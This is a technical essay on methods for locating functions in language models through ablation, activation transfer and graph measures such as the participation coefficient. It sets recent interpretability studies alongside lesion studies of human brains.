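Suppose a model answers 90% of 400 questions about capitals correctly, and ablating a module lowers this to 60%, a loss of 30 points. Five unrelated tasks lose 5 points on average. Of 100 matched random sets, the most damaging lowers recall by 9 points. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+n}$$

where n is the number of random sets and b the number that do at least as much damage as the module. Here b is 0, so p is 1/101, or about 0.01. The 1 in the numerator counts the module itself as one of the possible draws, so p is never zero. If the researcher had tested 30 modules, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of at most 1/600, which takes at least 599 random sets.

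This p-value applies only to the damage to recall. To test specificity, the researcher subtracts the drop on the other tasks from the drop in recall, for the module and for each random set. The difference is 25 points for the module. If no random set has a difference that large, p is again 1/101, and the researcher can conclude that recall depends on this module more than the other tasks do.

If the other tasks fell by 28 points instead of 5, the first p-value would still be 1/101, because the results for recall and the random sets would be the same. But recall would fall only 2 points more than the other tasks, which is less than the margin of error of about five points for an accuracy of 60% on 400 questions. The model would clearly depend on these units, but apparently for nearly everything it does. They might, for instance, carry information to the last token whatever the question.

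Losses in points can also hide differences between tasks. If the unrelated tasks are two-choice questions on which the model scored 78%, a loss of 28 points leaves it at 50%, the score expected from guessing. The model has lost all its ability on those tasks but only a third of its recall. Reporting each loss as a share of the model's original advantage over guessing is safer.

### Necessity, sufficiency and double dissociation

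A module is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. The module in the example is only partly necessary, since the model still recalls 60% of the capitals. A module is sufficient if supplying its activity produces the behaviour while the rest of the model works as usual. A researcher can test sufficiency by copying the module's activations from a run on "The capital of Finland is" into a run on "The capital of Norway is" and checking whether the answer changes to "Helsinki".

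Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. The behaviour may depend on a head that carries the country's name to the end of the prompt, even though that head cannot produce the behaviour alone. If two modules are duplicates, one may be sufficient even though the network can do without it.

Restoring an ablated module's activations within the same prompt is a weaker test than copying them into a run on another prompt. If the researcher restores every activation that the ablation removed, the model repeats the original run exactly, so the behaviour has to return. The result is informative only if the researcher restores some of the activations, such as those at certain tokens.

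A double dissociation needs two modules and two tasks:

| Ablated module | Loss on recall (points) | Loss on grammar (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall module | 30 | 5 |
| Grammar module | 4 | 25 |

The first row alone could mean that any serious damage harms recall more than grammar. The second row rules this out, because grammar suffers more there. The neurons that Han and colleagues selected for language and for formal reasoning come close to this pattern, since each set mattered much more in its own domain. A double dissociation doesn't show that two modules are entirely separate, because they can share some units while each also depends on units the other doesn't use.

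### What replaces the activations

Zero is not always a neutral value. If a unit's activation normally lies between 4 and 6, setting it to zero gives later layers an input they never received in training. The model may then fail because the input is abnormal, even if the unit carried no information the task needed.

Using the unit's average, 5, avoids this problem here, but not for a unit that is at 0 on half the prompts and at 10 on the rest. Its average is also 5, a value it never takes. Averages can also create abnormal combinations of values. If one unit is at 10 whenever another is at 0, and at 0 whenever the other is at 10, setting each to its average puts both at 5, which never happens in normal use.

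A third method, resampling, replaces all of the module's activations with those from another prompt. These values occur together when the model runs normally, but they may conflict with activations in the rest of the model. They may also carry information about the other prompt's answer, so the model can fail because of the information added as well as the information removed. Each method has its own fault, so a drop in performance that appears with all three is more convincing than one that appears only when the activations are set to zero.

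### Compensation by other units

Ablation can also make a module look less important than it is, because other parts of the model make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes cases, including some in factual recall, where ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units during training and might teach a model to cope without them.

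*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) used a million tokens of text to measure how much the rest of Pythia-1B compensates when an attention head is ablated. It compared each head's direct contribution to a token's score with the change in that score after ablation. If a head adds 2.0 to the score of "Helsinki" but removing it lowers the score by only 0.8, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 1.2. This self-repair occurred for many heads in later layers, though it was usually incomplete.

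Self-repair appeared even for heads in the last layer, which have no later heads or neurons to take over. The model's final normalisation can produce this effect because it scales the residual stream to a fixed size. Suppose the stream is (3, 4) and the head supplied the 4. Dividing by the length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). Without the head, the stream is (3, 0), which normalises to (1, 0). The first entry grows from 0.6 to 1 although no other unit changed its output, so apparent compensation is not always evidence of a backup.

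*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that compensation is already present in the intact model and that ablation only reveals it. It treats zero, mean and resample ablation as different doses of one intervention. If that is right, the amount of compensation depends on the ablation method, and two studies could disagree about the same head only because they ablated it differently.

In the worked example, strong compensation might reduce the loss on recall from 30 points to 8. Ablating one of the random sets would then do more damage than ablating the module, and the researcher might wrongly discard the module. Ablating the backups too can prevent this mistake. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested its method for finding backup heads on a known GPT-2 circuit that picks the right name to end a sentence. Adding the backup heads to the circuit reduced a measure of its incompleteness from 0.47 to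 0.24. When the researchers removed the main heads and kept the backups from responding, the model's preference for the right name dropped sharply, so the backups had been compensating for much of the loss. In eight other models, adding the backups also completed circuits better than adding matched random heads did.

### From a graph component to a causal test

The most complete example of going from a graph to an intervention comes from Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*. They gave Gemma 2 2B three tasks: naming the capital, currency or language of ten countries, translating 11 words into three languages, and transforming eight verbs in five ways, such as into the past tense. The intact model answered every question correctly. For each prompt, they built a graph of sparse features:

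1. In each layer, they kept the features that were among the five most active at any token.
2. They linked features in adjacent layers if their activations over the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9.
3. They removed features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text, along with any that had no links left.
4. They treated each connected group of the remaining features as a component.

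This division is simpler than one that maximises modularity, because any chain of links puts features in the same component. The links are also weak evidence that features work together. A prompt has only a few dozen tokens, and the name of the country in question appears once, so two features active only on the word "China" have a correlation of 1 whether or not one affects the other. The features describe the residual stream, which carries information forward through the layers, so a component may consist largely of features that represent the same information at successive layers.

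For most prompts, two or three components affected the output much more than the others. Deng and colleagues then chose the components for each country, word or relation by hand. They chose the country components partly by how ablation changed the answers, so their later ablation results for countries are not an independent test. The features' written labels were little help, and none of the components from prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain.

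When the prompt asked for China's capital, the intact model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China component, its top answers were Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (9.5%), which are capitals of other countries. Without the component for capitals, it spread its probability across many words, including "the", "China" and "Beijing". The two components therefore contribute different parts of the question, the country and the request for its capital.

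In a second experiment, they ablated a component that matched the prompt and amplified a different one. Success meant giving the answer to a question that the prompt had not asked. Asked for China's language with the Nigeria component amplified, for example, the model answered "English". These are the success rates:

| Task | Changing the country, word or verb | Changing the relation | Changing both |
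|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The results for countries are strong evidence, partly because the prompts were worded differently from those used to build the graphs. Deng and colleagues report no matched random sets, but that matters less here than for ablation, because general damage is unlikely to produce the correct capital of a particular other country. In 12 of the 270 trials that changed the country, the two countries share a currency or language, so the trial would count as a success even if the intervention had no effect. Excluding these trials lowers the success rate only from 96% to 95%.

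They also chose the amplification strength that gave the most successes on these same trials. This probably inflated the country result only slightly, since the two neighbouring strengths gave 84% and 87%. But the method needs careful tuning, because success fell to 54% at twice the best strength.

The graph contributes less than the table suggests. With only the most influential feature for each country and relation, the success rates for country facts were 83%, 83% and 75%. Grouping the features added 10 to 15 percentage points, so one feature accounted for most of the success.

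Amplifying the Nigeria component has much the same effect as changing the country's name in the prompt to Nigeria. The rest of the model then retrieves "Abuja". The experiment therefore shows where the model represents the country, but not where it stores the capital.

Ablation was much more specific for country facts than for verbs. With the components for some country facts ablated, the model still answered every question about other country facts and verbs correctly, and got 93% of the translations right. Ablating the verb components lowered accuracy by 27 points on country facts, 36 on translation and 37 on other verb questions, which resembles the version of the worked example where accuracy falls on every task. In the table's trials that changed only the relation, the model never gave the right synonym, antonym or past tense. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may represent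 such relations better.

The country results held up in Gemma 2 9B, with success rates of 93%, 97% and 92%. No other tasks were tested in that model.

### The failure on transcoders

The method worked much less well with features from transcoders, which describe what each MLP computes. When Deng and colleagues tried to change the language of a translation, they succeeded 98% of the time with features of the residual stream, but at most 27% of the time with transcoder features. With transcoders, they also found components that affected the output for only seven of the 11 words.

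They also had to lower the correlation threshold from 0.9 to 0.7. This produced large, overlapping components, so they kept only the features unique to each language. On some prompts, they could ablate nearly all the most active features without changing the answer. They attribute this at least partly to information in the error term, the part of the activations that the transcoder does not reproduce. The residual stream also carries information past the MLPs, so the answer may not have depended on the ablated features at all.

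Some of the transcoder components did contain features that other researchers had shown to affect the output language. A component can therefore contain relevant features but too few of them to control the behaviour. If a module fails this test, it may not explain the behaviour well, or its units may not describe the model well.

### Predicting performance from a graph

*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* instead used graphs to predict how well a model handles a text. The researchers recorded one layer's residual stream while a model read about 10,000 texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens each. For every text, they computed the correlations between all pairs of entries in the stream, which they call neurons. They then trained a probe, a simple predictor, to estimate the model's perplexity on the text from these correlations alone.

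The graph probes explained 85% to 91% of the variance in perplexity on new texts for GPT-2, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, compared with 39% to 43% for probes trained on activations. The graph probes still explained more than 60% when the researchers kept only 1% of the connections.

However, the graph probes had far more inputs, since GPT-2 has 768 entries per layer but 294,528 correlations between them. Differences in text length might also help the graph probes. Chance correlations are typically about 0.06 over 256 independent tokens and 0.03 over 1,024, so the matrix carries information about length, and models tend to predict text better when they have more context. Repeating the comparison with texts of equal length would show whether length affects the result.

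Even a probe that predicted perplexity perfectly wouldn't show which units perform a function. Repetitive text, for example, is easy to predict and may also make the activations of many units rise and fall together. A probe could use those correlations to predict low perplexity even if the units had no effect on the model's output. The researchers also say they have not yet examined modularity.

Their interventions come closer to locating something. In five Qwen2.5 models, they zeroed the 1% of entries in a middle layer with the highest degree, meaning the strongest overall correlations with other entries. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 45.4% in the smallest model and 69.8% in the largest, while disabling random entries made almost no difference. If these are relative losses, a 69.8% loss would take a model from 80% to 24%, about the score expected from guessing on MMLU's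 four-choice questions.

A fall to chance suggests that the model had stopped working in general. The researchers interpret the hubs that stay the same on every text as a default network, a core pattern of connections that persists across tasks. Such hubs are poor candidates for the location of any one ability. It is also unclear whether they matter because of their connections. The 1% is only about nine entries in the smallest model and 51 in the largest, and a few unusually large entries could account for much of the damage. Comparing hubs with non-hubs of similar activation size would help settle this.

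The researchers also found a unit that seemed to specialise in a subject, without using the graph. They held individual entries of Qwen2.5-0.5B at fixed values and looked for effects that differed between subjects. One entry in the twelfth layer changed the model's answers on science, technology and mathematics 3.57 times as much as those on social science. Because they selected this entry as the most striking in a long search, its effect needs a new test on other questions. The model's science answers may also be less certain, so that any disturbance would change them more easily. Finding another entry that changes social science answers more than science answers would rule out that explanation.

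### Heads that look specific

Units that a model uses for many tasks can look specific to one task if the comparison is too narrow. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, ablated five attention heads in Qwen2.5-7B that seemed to specialise in arithmetic. This lowered the log-probability of the correct arithmetic answer by 0.364, but by no more than 0.051 on any other kind of question. But in a check of the model's actual answers that included more comparison questions, accuracy fell by 9.2 points on arithmetic and by up to 10.0 points on the other questions, mainly those about clock times. One of the five heads accounts for most of the effect, and it appears to support whatever answer the model is about to give.

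Quirke distinguishes four kinds of evidence that a head has a particular role:

- Necessity means that removing the head impairs the behaviour.
- Decodability means that a simple classifier can read information about the task from the head's output.
- Reversal means that putting the head's original output back in the same prompt repairs the damage.
- Transfer means that moving the output to another prompt makes the model perform the first prompt's computation there.

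The study covers three models with seven or eight billion parameters and five kinds of question: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates, and times. It includes a full transfer test for about eight of the 15 combinations of model and question type.

One head in Qwen2.5-7B shows how the first three checks can mislead. It was the leading member of a set of five heads whose removal divided the probability of the correct answer by about 6.5 on questions about adding and subtracting times, and by at most 1.6 on other questions. Restoring this head's output at the prompt's tokens reversed 82% of the damage from removing it. Quirke then copied its output from a question about adding times into one about subtracting them, and the probability of the first question's answer rose by a factor of 3.4. The factor was 3.8 when both questions asked for the same operation, so the head had carried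 over something about the first prompt in general rather than the instruction to add.

In the main results, six single heads and two sets of five heads passed the first three checks when activity was restored at the prompt's tokens. All eight failed the transfer test. Their outputs had almost no effect on the new prompt, lowered the score of the expected answer, or had no more effect than the controls.

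Some of these failures are little evidence about transfer, because the decodability check was lenient. In Mistral-7B, a classifier that read the outputs of five heads recognised comparison questions with 91% accuracy. But a classifier that read only the leading head was right just 4% of the time about which of five comparisons a question asked for, when guessing would give 20%, so there is no reason to expect that head to transfer a particular comparison.

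The transfer test is also hard to pass, because the new prompt still contains its own instruction. Quirke checked the method with a direction in the residual stream already known to represent a task. Adding it raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but success stayed at zero when the prompt asked for the opposite. A head could therefore help select an operation and still fail the test, because the rest of the model still follows the written instruction.

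This may explain why Deng and colleagues, unlike Quirke, could override a prompt. They removed the prompt's own component before amplifying another, and they changed features in many layers at once. Quirke replaced the output of one to five heads and left the rest of the original instruction in place. For a module found in a graph, the fairer test is to ablate its counterpart in the new prompt and then transfer the whole module. The researcher should then repeat the transfer from a source prompt that asks for the same computation as the new prompt. Without that control, the time-arithmetic head would have seemed to transfer addition.

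## Where the comparison with brains breaks down

The best evidence that the participation coefficient, P, identifies important brain regions comes from patients with damage from strokes, injuries or tumours. Neuroscientists study these patients because they cannot ablate a region of a human brain for an experiment.

### Damage to regions with high participation

For *Focal Brain Lesions to Critical Locations Cause Widespread Disruption* (2012), Gratton, Nomura and colleagues scanned 35 patients at rest, 25 of whom had had a stroke, along with 24 healthy adults. They built a graph for each person from the correlations between about 90 brain regions, and divided it into modules by maximising modularity, Q. The average graph of the healthy adults split into four modules, and they used it to calculate P for every region. Each patient's damage score was the average P of the damaged regions, weighted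 by how much of each region the lesion had destroyed.

Patients with higher damage scores based on P had less modular brains (r = −0.41, for graphs that kept 15% of possible connections). A damage score based on within-module degree, z, showed no such relationship (r = 0.14), and neither did lesion size. The relationship with P also appeared in the undamaged hemisphere (r = −0.44, for graphs that kept 20% of possible connections).

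With 35 patients, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.41 runs from about −0.65 to −0.09. The whole-brain result was fairly stable across five densities (−0.28 to −0.41), but the correlation in the undamaged hemisphere ranged from −0.09 to −0.44. Gratton and colleagues also found that patients had lower modularity than healthy adults. This is weaker evidence because the patients were 60 years old on average and the healthy adults 24, and each healthy adult was scanned for about 43 minutes, compared with ten for each patient.

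The direction of the main result is surprising, because deleting a connector from a graph should raise Q. In the eight-node graph, deleting node 4, one end of the bridge, raises Q from 0.423 to 0.444, while deleting node 1 lowers it to 0.355. Simulated lesions have the same effect, according to *Investigating the network consequences of focal brain lesions*. In *Identification and Classification of Hubs in Brain Networks*, a 2007 study of macaque and cat brain wiring, deleting connector hubs also raised the small-world index, because clustering increased more than path length. A higher index therefore does not always indicate a healthier network.

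Gratton and colleagues conclude that losing a connector removes some edges from the brain's graph and also makes the rest of the graph reorganise. The result for the undamaged hemisphere supports this. But the effect may differ between important regions. In *Brain hubs in lesion models*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2017) studied 96 patients and found two types of region. Damage to one type was associated with a change towards a more integrated network, and damage to the other with a change in a different direction.

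Modularity is a property of the graph, so a change in it does not show that a patient has lost any abilities. Warren and colleagues tested abilities directly in 30 patients. Nineteen had damage to one of six "target" regions, whose activity correlated with several brain systems. The other 11 had damage to one of two "control" regions, which had many connections but not across several systems. According to the University of Iowa's *Research may help inform prognosis and rehabilitation efforts* (2014), the target group had significant impairments in nine areas of cognition and the control group in three. Part of that difference could be due to the control group's smaller size, which makes an equally large impairment less likely to reach significance. The stronger evidence is that the target group did significantly worse than the control group in seven of the nine areas.

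*Cognitive impairment after focal brain lesions* (Reber, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), a larger study, found weaker support for P. Two of its researchers had also worked on the 2014 study. In groups of 402 and 102 patients, damage to white matter where many fibres run close together was associated with cognitive impairment. Damage to grey-matter regions with high P, or with high scores on six other measures, had a weaker and less consistent association. The evidence from brains therefore supports P as one sign of an important region, but not as the best one. It also suggests that cutting the connections between regions can do more harm than damaging the regions themselves.

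### Degree and module size

Before 2013, neuroscientists often identified hubs by degree. Power, Schlaggar and colleagues (2013) argue in *Evidence for hubs in human functional brain networks* that this is a mistake in correlation graphs, because a region's degree depends substantially on the size of its module.

Suppose all 40 regions of a large module follow the same signal and therefore correlate with one another. Each has a degree of 39, even if none has a special role. A region in a module of ten might correlate with the other nine regions in its module and with two regions in each of five other modules. Its degree is only 19, so a ranking by degree would put it below all 40 members of the large module, even though its P is 0.72 and theirs is 0. Power and colleagues therefore recommend looking for regions that participate in several modules.

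The same objection applies to language models when researchers rank units by degree in a correlation graph, as *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* does, because units in larger modules tend to have higher degrees. Pedersen and colleagues showed that the participation coefficient, P, tends instead to be lower in large modules. A unit can therefore have both a high degree and a low P just because its module is large.

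### Position and the cost of wiring

Brain regions have physical positions, and longer fibres between them take up more space and energy. Modular wiring therefore benefits a brain even if the modules don't divide up functions. If each group of four in the eight-node graph occupies its own area, with distances of 1 between nodes within a group and 5 between nodes in different groups, the 13 edges have a total length of 12 + 5 = 17. If the same number of edges joined randomly chosen pairs, their total length would average about 43. Dense local groups with a few long links keep everything connected with less fibre.

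Achterberg and colleagues built this cost into artificial networks in 2023. Their spatially embedded recurrent networks are networks with feedback connections in which every unit has a position in three-dimensional space. During training, the network has to solve its task while keeping down the cost of its connections. If the cost depends on distance alone, the penalty is

$$\gamma\sum_{i,j}|w_{ij}|\,d_{ij}$$

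where w_ij is the weight between units i and j, d_ij is the distance between them, and γ sets the importance of the cost (it is unrelated to the resolution parameter of Q). Without d_ij, this would be an ordinary penalty that favours sparse networks. The full version also takes into account how easily signals can travel between two units through the rest of the network.

The trained networks developed modules and a small-world structure, as brains do. *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (2024) extended the method to several combinations of these costs. It trained groups of 1,000 networks with continuous activations and groups of 100 networks whose units communicate by brief pulses, as real neurons do, while gradually raising γ. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) also applies features of the cortex to recurrent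 networks.

Unlike a brain, a transformer has no default penalty on long-distance connections. A head in the first layer can influence one in the last layer through the residual stream as easily as it can influence one in the second. Researchers could give the units positions and add a distance penalty, but the penalty would then be the first explanation to consider for any spatial clusters in the trained model.

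*The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) tested brain-like wiring in a network with no penalty on wiring. One version of the network allowed recurrent connections only inside modules, another allowed some connections between modules, and a third had small-world wiring. With the number of connections held fixed, none of them performed differently from a version with random recurrent connections. This shows that copying a brain's wiring pattern need not help a network when wiring carries no penalty. It does not show that modular wiring is useless in general, because the feed-forward connections were the same in every version and may have provided most of what the task needed.

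Brains and transformers need different null models for Q. In a brain, a high Q may only mean that nearby regions tend to connect, so testing for anything beyond geometry requires random graphs that preserve the distances between connected regions. In a transformer, geometry cannot explain a high Q, but shared inputs and similar activity in neighbouring layers can. The small-world index also loses its usual interpretation in a transformer, because high clustering with a few long-range links is an efficient design only if long links use more resources than short ones.

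### Regions and units

A brain region is a piece of tissue. Researchers can draw its borders differently (the studies in earlier sections used 234, 333 or 463 regions), but the tissue a stroke destroys does not depend on the atlas. The units of a language model depend more on the researcher's choices, because features vary with the dictionary used to extract them and some axes of the activation space are arbitrary.

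Merging or splitting units changes P directly. Suppose one unit has ten links, all in a grammar module, and another has ten, all in a geography module. Both have P = 0. Describing them as one unit gives that unit P = 0.5, so it appears to be a connector although nothing in the network has changed. Averaging over a brain region can also make it look like a connector, because the region contains many neurons with different connections. However, neuroscientists can compare the region's borders with anatomy that exists independently of the graph.

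Brain studies also face a measurement problem that studies of a single language model avoid. In *Three Distinct Sets of Connector Hubs Integrate Human Brain Function*, Gordon, Lynch and colleagues (2018) warn that averaging brain scans over many people may make regions look more interconnected than they are. Suppose one location belongs to module A in half of the people and to module B in the other half. If it correlates at 0.6 with its own module and at 0 with the other, its average correlation with each module is 0.3. At a cut-off of 0.2, the average graph links it equally to both modules and gives it P = 0.5, although its P is 0 in every person.

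Gratton and colleagues calculated P from such an average over 24 people. The average's modules had a mean similarity of 0.59 to those of the individual people, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the regions they scored as connectors may therefore belong to different modules in different people. The corresponding mistake with a language model is to average over tasks that use the same heads differently.

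### Time, feedback and direction

Gratton and colleagues measured patients' brain activity once every two seconds and filtered the data to keep slow fluctuations with periods of 12 to 111 seconds. Signals can pass back and forth between regions many times during one such fluctuation, so damage to one region can alter activity in the regions that send signals to it as well as those that receive them.

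While a transformer processes a fixed text, influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. Ablating a head in layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B cannot change the activity of any other head in layers 1 to 21, so about a quarter of the correlations among the remaining 671 heads stay exactly the same. Ablating a head in the last layer changes none of these correlations. It only deletes the head, as in the simulated lesions, and cannot cause the kind of reorganisation that Gratton and colleagues describe.

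A study that measures how Q changes after each ablation would therefore have to compare heads at the same depth, because early heads have more heads downstream and might appear more important for the network's organisation for that reason alone. If the model writes its own text, an ablation can also affect earlier layers, because a changed output word becomes part of the next input. Using a fixed text prevents this.

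Tokens are also a poor substitute for time for inferring the direction of influence. In a brain recording, if one region's activity regularly precedes another's, the first may be influencing the second. In a transformer, a head in layer 5 can influence a head in layer 10 at the same token, with no delay between their activations. An analysis that looked only for delays from one token to the next would miss this influence. It might also find a delayed relationship between two heads even if neither influences the other, because one responds to adjectives and the other to the nouns that usually follow them. This problem applies to the study of synergy by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, which relates activity at one token to activity at the next.

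The choice of activity to record also matters. Neuroscientists can scan patients who are not performing a task and treat the resulting graph as a baseline for the brain. A language model has no resting state, because it is active only when it processes text.

### One channel for all modules

A nerve fibre connects particular places in the brain, so a researcher can tell whether it lies within a module or joins two. In a transformer, attention heads and neurons mostly communicate through the residual stream, which every layer reads from and writes to. If an edge means that one head could send information to another, every pair of heads in different layers has an edge.

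Suppose we divide Gemma's 42 layers into six modules of seven consecutive layers. Every head then has 96 possible links inside its module and 112 to each of the other five. Its P is 0.8328, and the maximum for six modules is 0.8333, so all 672 heads are almost perfect connectors. Q is −0.02. Any differences in P must come from how strongly the heads use these possible links, so they depend on the measure of strength and the cut-off that the researcher chooses.

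The shared channel also reduces the need for connectors. A signal between two brain regions with no direct fibre between them has to pass through a third region, and damage there can interrupt it. In a transformer, a head in layer 30 can read the output of a head in layer 3 from the residual stream without any unit in between relaying it. A unit that appears to lie on the path between two modules may therefore be dispensable.

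Only attention heads can move information from one token to another. A head that moves "Finland" to the end of the prompt may be essential even if most of its measured connections lie in one module. A graph with one node per head that pools activity over tokens does not represent this movement. Giving each head a separate node at each token would represent it, but even a ten-token prompt would then require 6,720 nodes for Gemma's heads.

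White matter has no exact counterpart in large neural networks. The closest may be the residual stream. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that ablating some of its entries can impair nearly everything a model does. Similarly, Reber and colleagues found that damage to dense bundles of fibres is especially harmful. In both cases, though, widespread impairment may show only that the lesion hit a channel that many functions use.

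### Structure without a matching function

Even in a brain, a graph module may not have a function of its own. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) notes that some brain regions seem to be inherently multifunctional, so locating single functions is not enough to describe them.

Artificial networks allow a more direct test, because researchers can build the modules themselves. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, trained networks with structurally separate modules to see whether each module took on its own function. Separation did not guarantee specialisation unless the separation was extreme. Specialisation was more likely when the network had few resources to spare.

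Resources could affect what a module learns in ways that the graph may not show. Suppose module A receives information about grammar and module B receives information about geography, with a few connections between them. If A has many idle neurons, it can receive some of B's information and learn parts of both tasks. But if A has barely enough neurons for grammar, learning geography as well would make it worse at grammar.

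It is hard to say which case a large language model resembles. It has no limit on wiring, but superposition implies that it has fewer neurons than features, so neurons may be scarce even when connections are not. Han and colleagues found that several large models use largely different neurons for language and for formal reasoning. This suggests that functions can separate without a limit on wiring, though not necessarily into graph modules.

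*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) tested neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understand completely. Jonas and Kording simulated a classic microprocessor running video games and analysed it as if it were a brain. The methods found structure in the data but did not reveal how the processor works. For example, removing some transistors stopped only one of the games. Those transistors are not specific to that game, because each performs a small part of a basic operation, such as adding two numbers, that the game happened to need.

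Researchers can easily make the same mistake with a language model by assuming that the task that fails when a head is ablated describes what the head computes. If ablating a head stops the model from recalling capitals but leaves grammar intact, the head may perform a more general operation that recalling capitals requires and the grammar test does not.

### The advantage of complete access

Artificial networks are usually considered much easier to study than brains. Gratton and colleagues had one lesion per patient, could not choose its location, and compared patients with other people because they had no scans from before the damage. A researcher with a language model can record every unit, remove any of 672 heads, restore it exactly, and repeat the experiment on the same prompts, with the unablated model as a perfect control.

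Researchers can also damage a neural network more selectively than any stroke damages a brain, by cutting a single connection. A unit adds its output to the residual stream, so they can subtract that output from the input of one later head and leave it in place for all the others. This lets them test whether a link between two modules matters without removing the unit at either end.

Complete access is a real advantage, but it is not enough to explain a network. Jonas and Kording could record everything in their microprocessor and run any experiment on it, yet the standard analyses failed to explain it. Access helps most when a researcher uses it to distinguish between specific explanations, as in a transfer test.

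Researchers with complete access to a model can also avoid some weaknesses of the brain evidence. They can repeat the whole analysis in a day, so they have little reason to rely on one division of the graph, one density or an approximate measure of importance.

### Connector regions and important heads

In brains, damage to regions with high P is associated with wide impairments. Huang and colleagues found that the most important attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B tend to have low P. It is tempting to conclude that brains depend on connectors while language models depend on specialists, but the two kinds of study differ in almost every part of the measurement:

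| | Lesion studies | Study of attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 35 patients in one study and 30 in the other | One model with 672 heads |
| Nodes | Regions containing very many neurons | Single heads |
| Connections | Correlated activity at rest | Correlated query vectors while answering puzzles |
| Source of P | Scans of other people | The same model |
| Damage | Permanent lesions, often covering several regions | None, as importance is the effect of a very small change in one head's output |
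| Outcome | Modularity of the graph, or impairments across nine areas of cognition | Loss on one set of puzzles |

The conflict could arise solely because the studies measured different outcomes. Suppose that removing head A raises a model's loss by 10 on puzzles and has no effect on four other tasks, while removing head B raises the loss by 3 on all five. Head A ranks first by damage to puzzles, but B ranks first by number of impaired tasks and by total damage. If A has low P and B has high P, these results are consistent with both the lesion studies and the study of heads. Gratton and colleagues predict this pattern for brains, with damage to hubs within a module causing specific impairments and damage to connectors causing a wider range.

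The kind of damage also matters. Patients lose whole regions, and the rest of the brain then has months or years to adapt. The importance scores for heads are computed without removing any heads. When researchers do remove a head, any compensation by the rest of the model happens immediately, without further learning.

Some of the difference may also come from P itself, because heads without edges and differences in module size may have distorted the scores in the study of heads.

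A fair comparison would completely ablate each head of one model and measure the damage in several domains, such as the four that Han and colleagues used. It would exclude heads without edges and compare heads of similar degree in the same layer. If high-P heads impaired more domains but did less damage to each, the model would resemble the brain in this respect. If low-P heads did more damage in every domain, that would be a good reason to look for a difference between brains and transformers. The residual stream would be an obvious candidate because it lets modules exchange information without relying on connectors.
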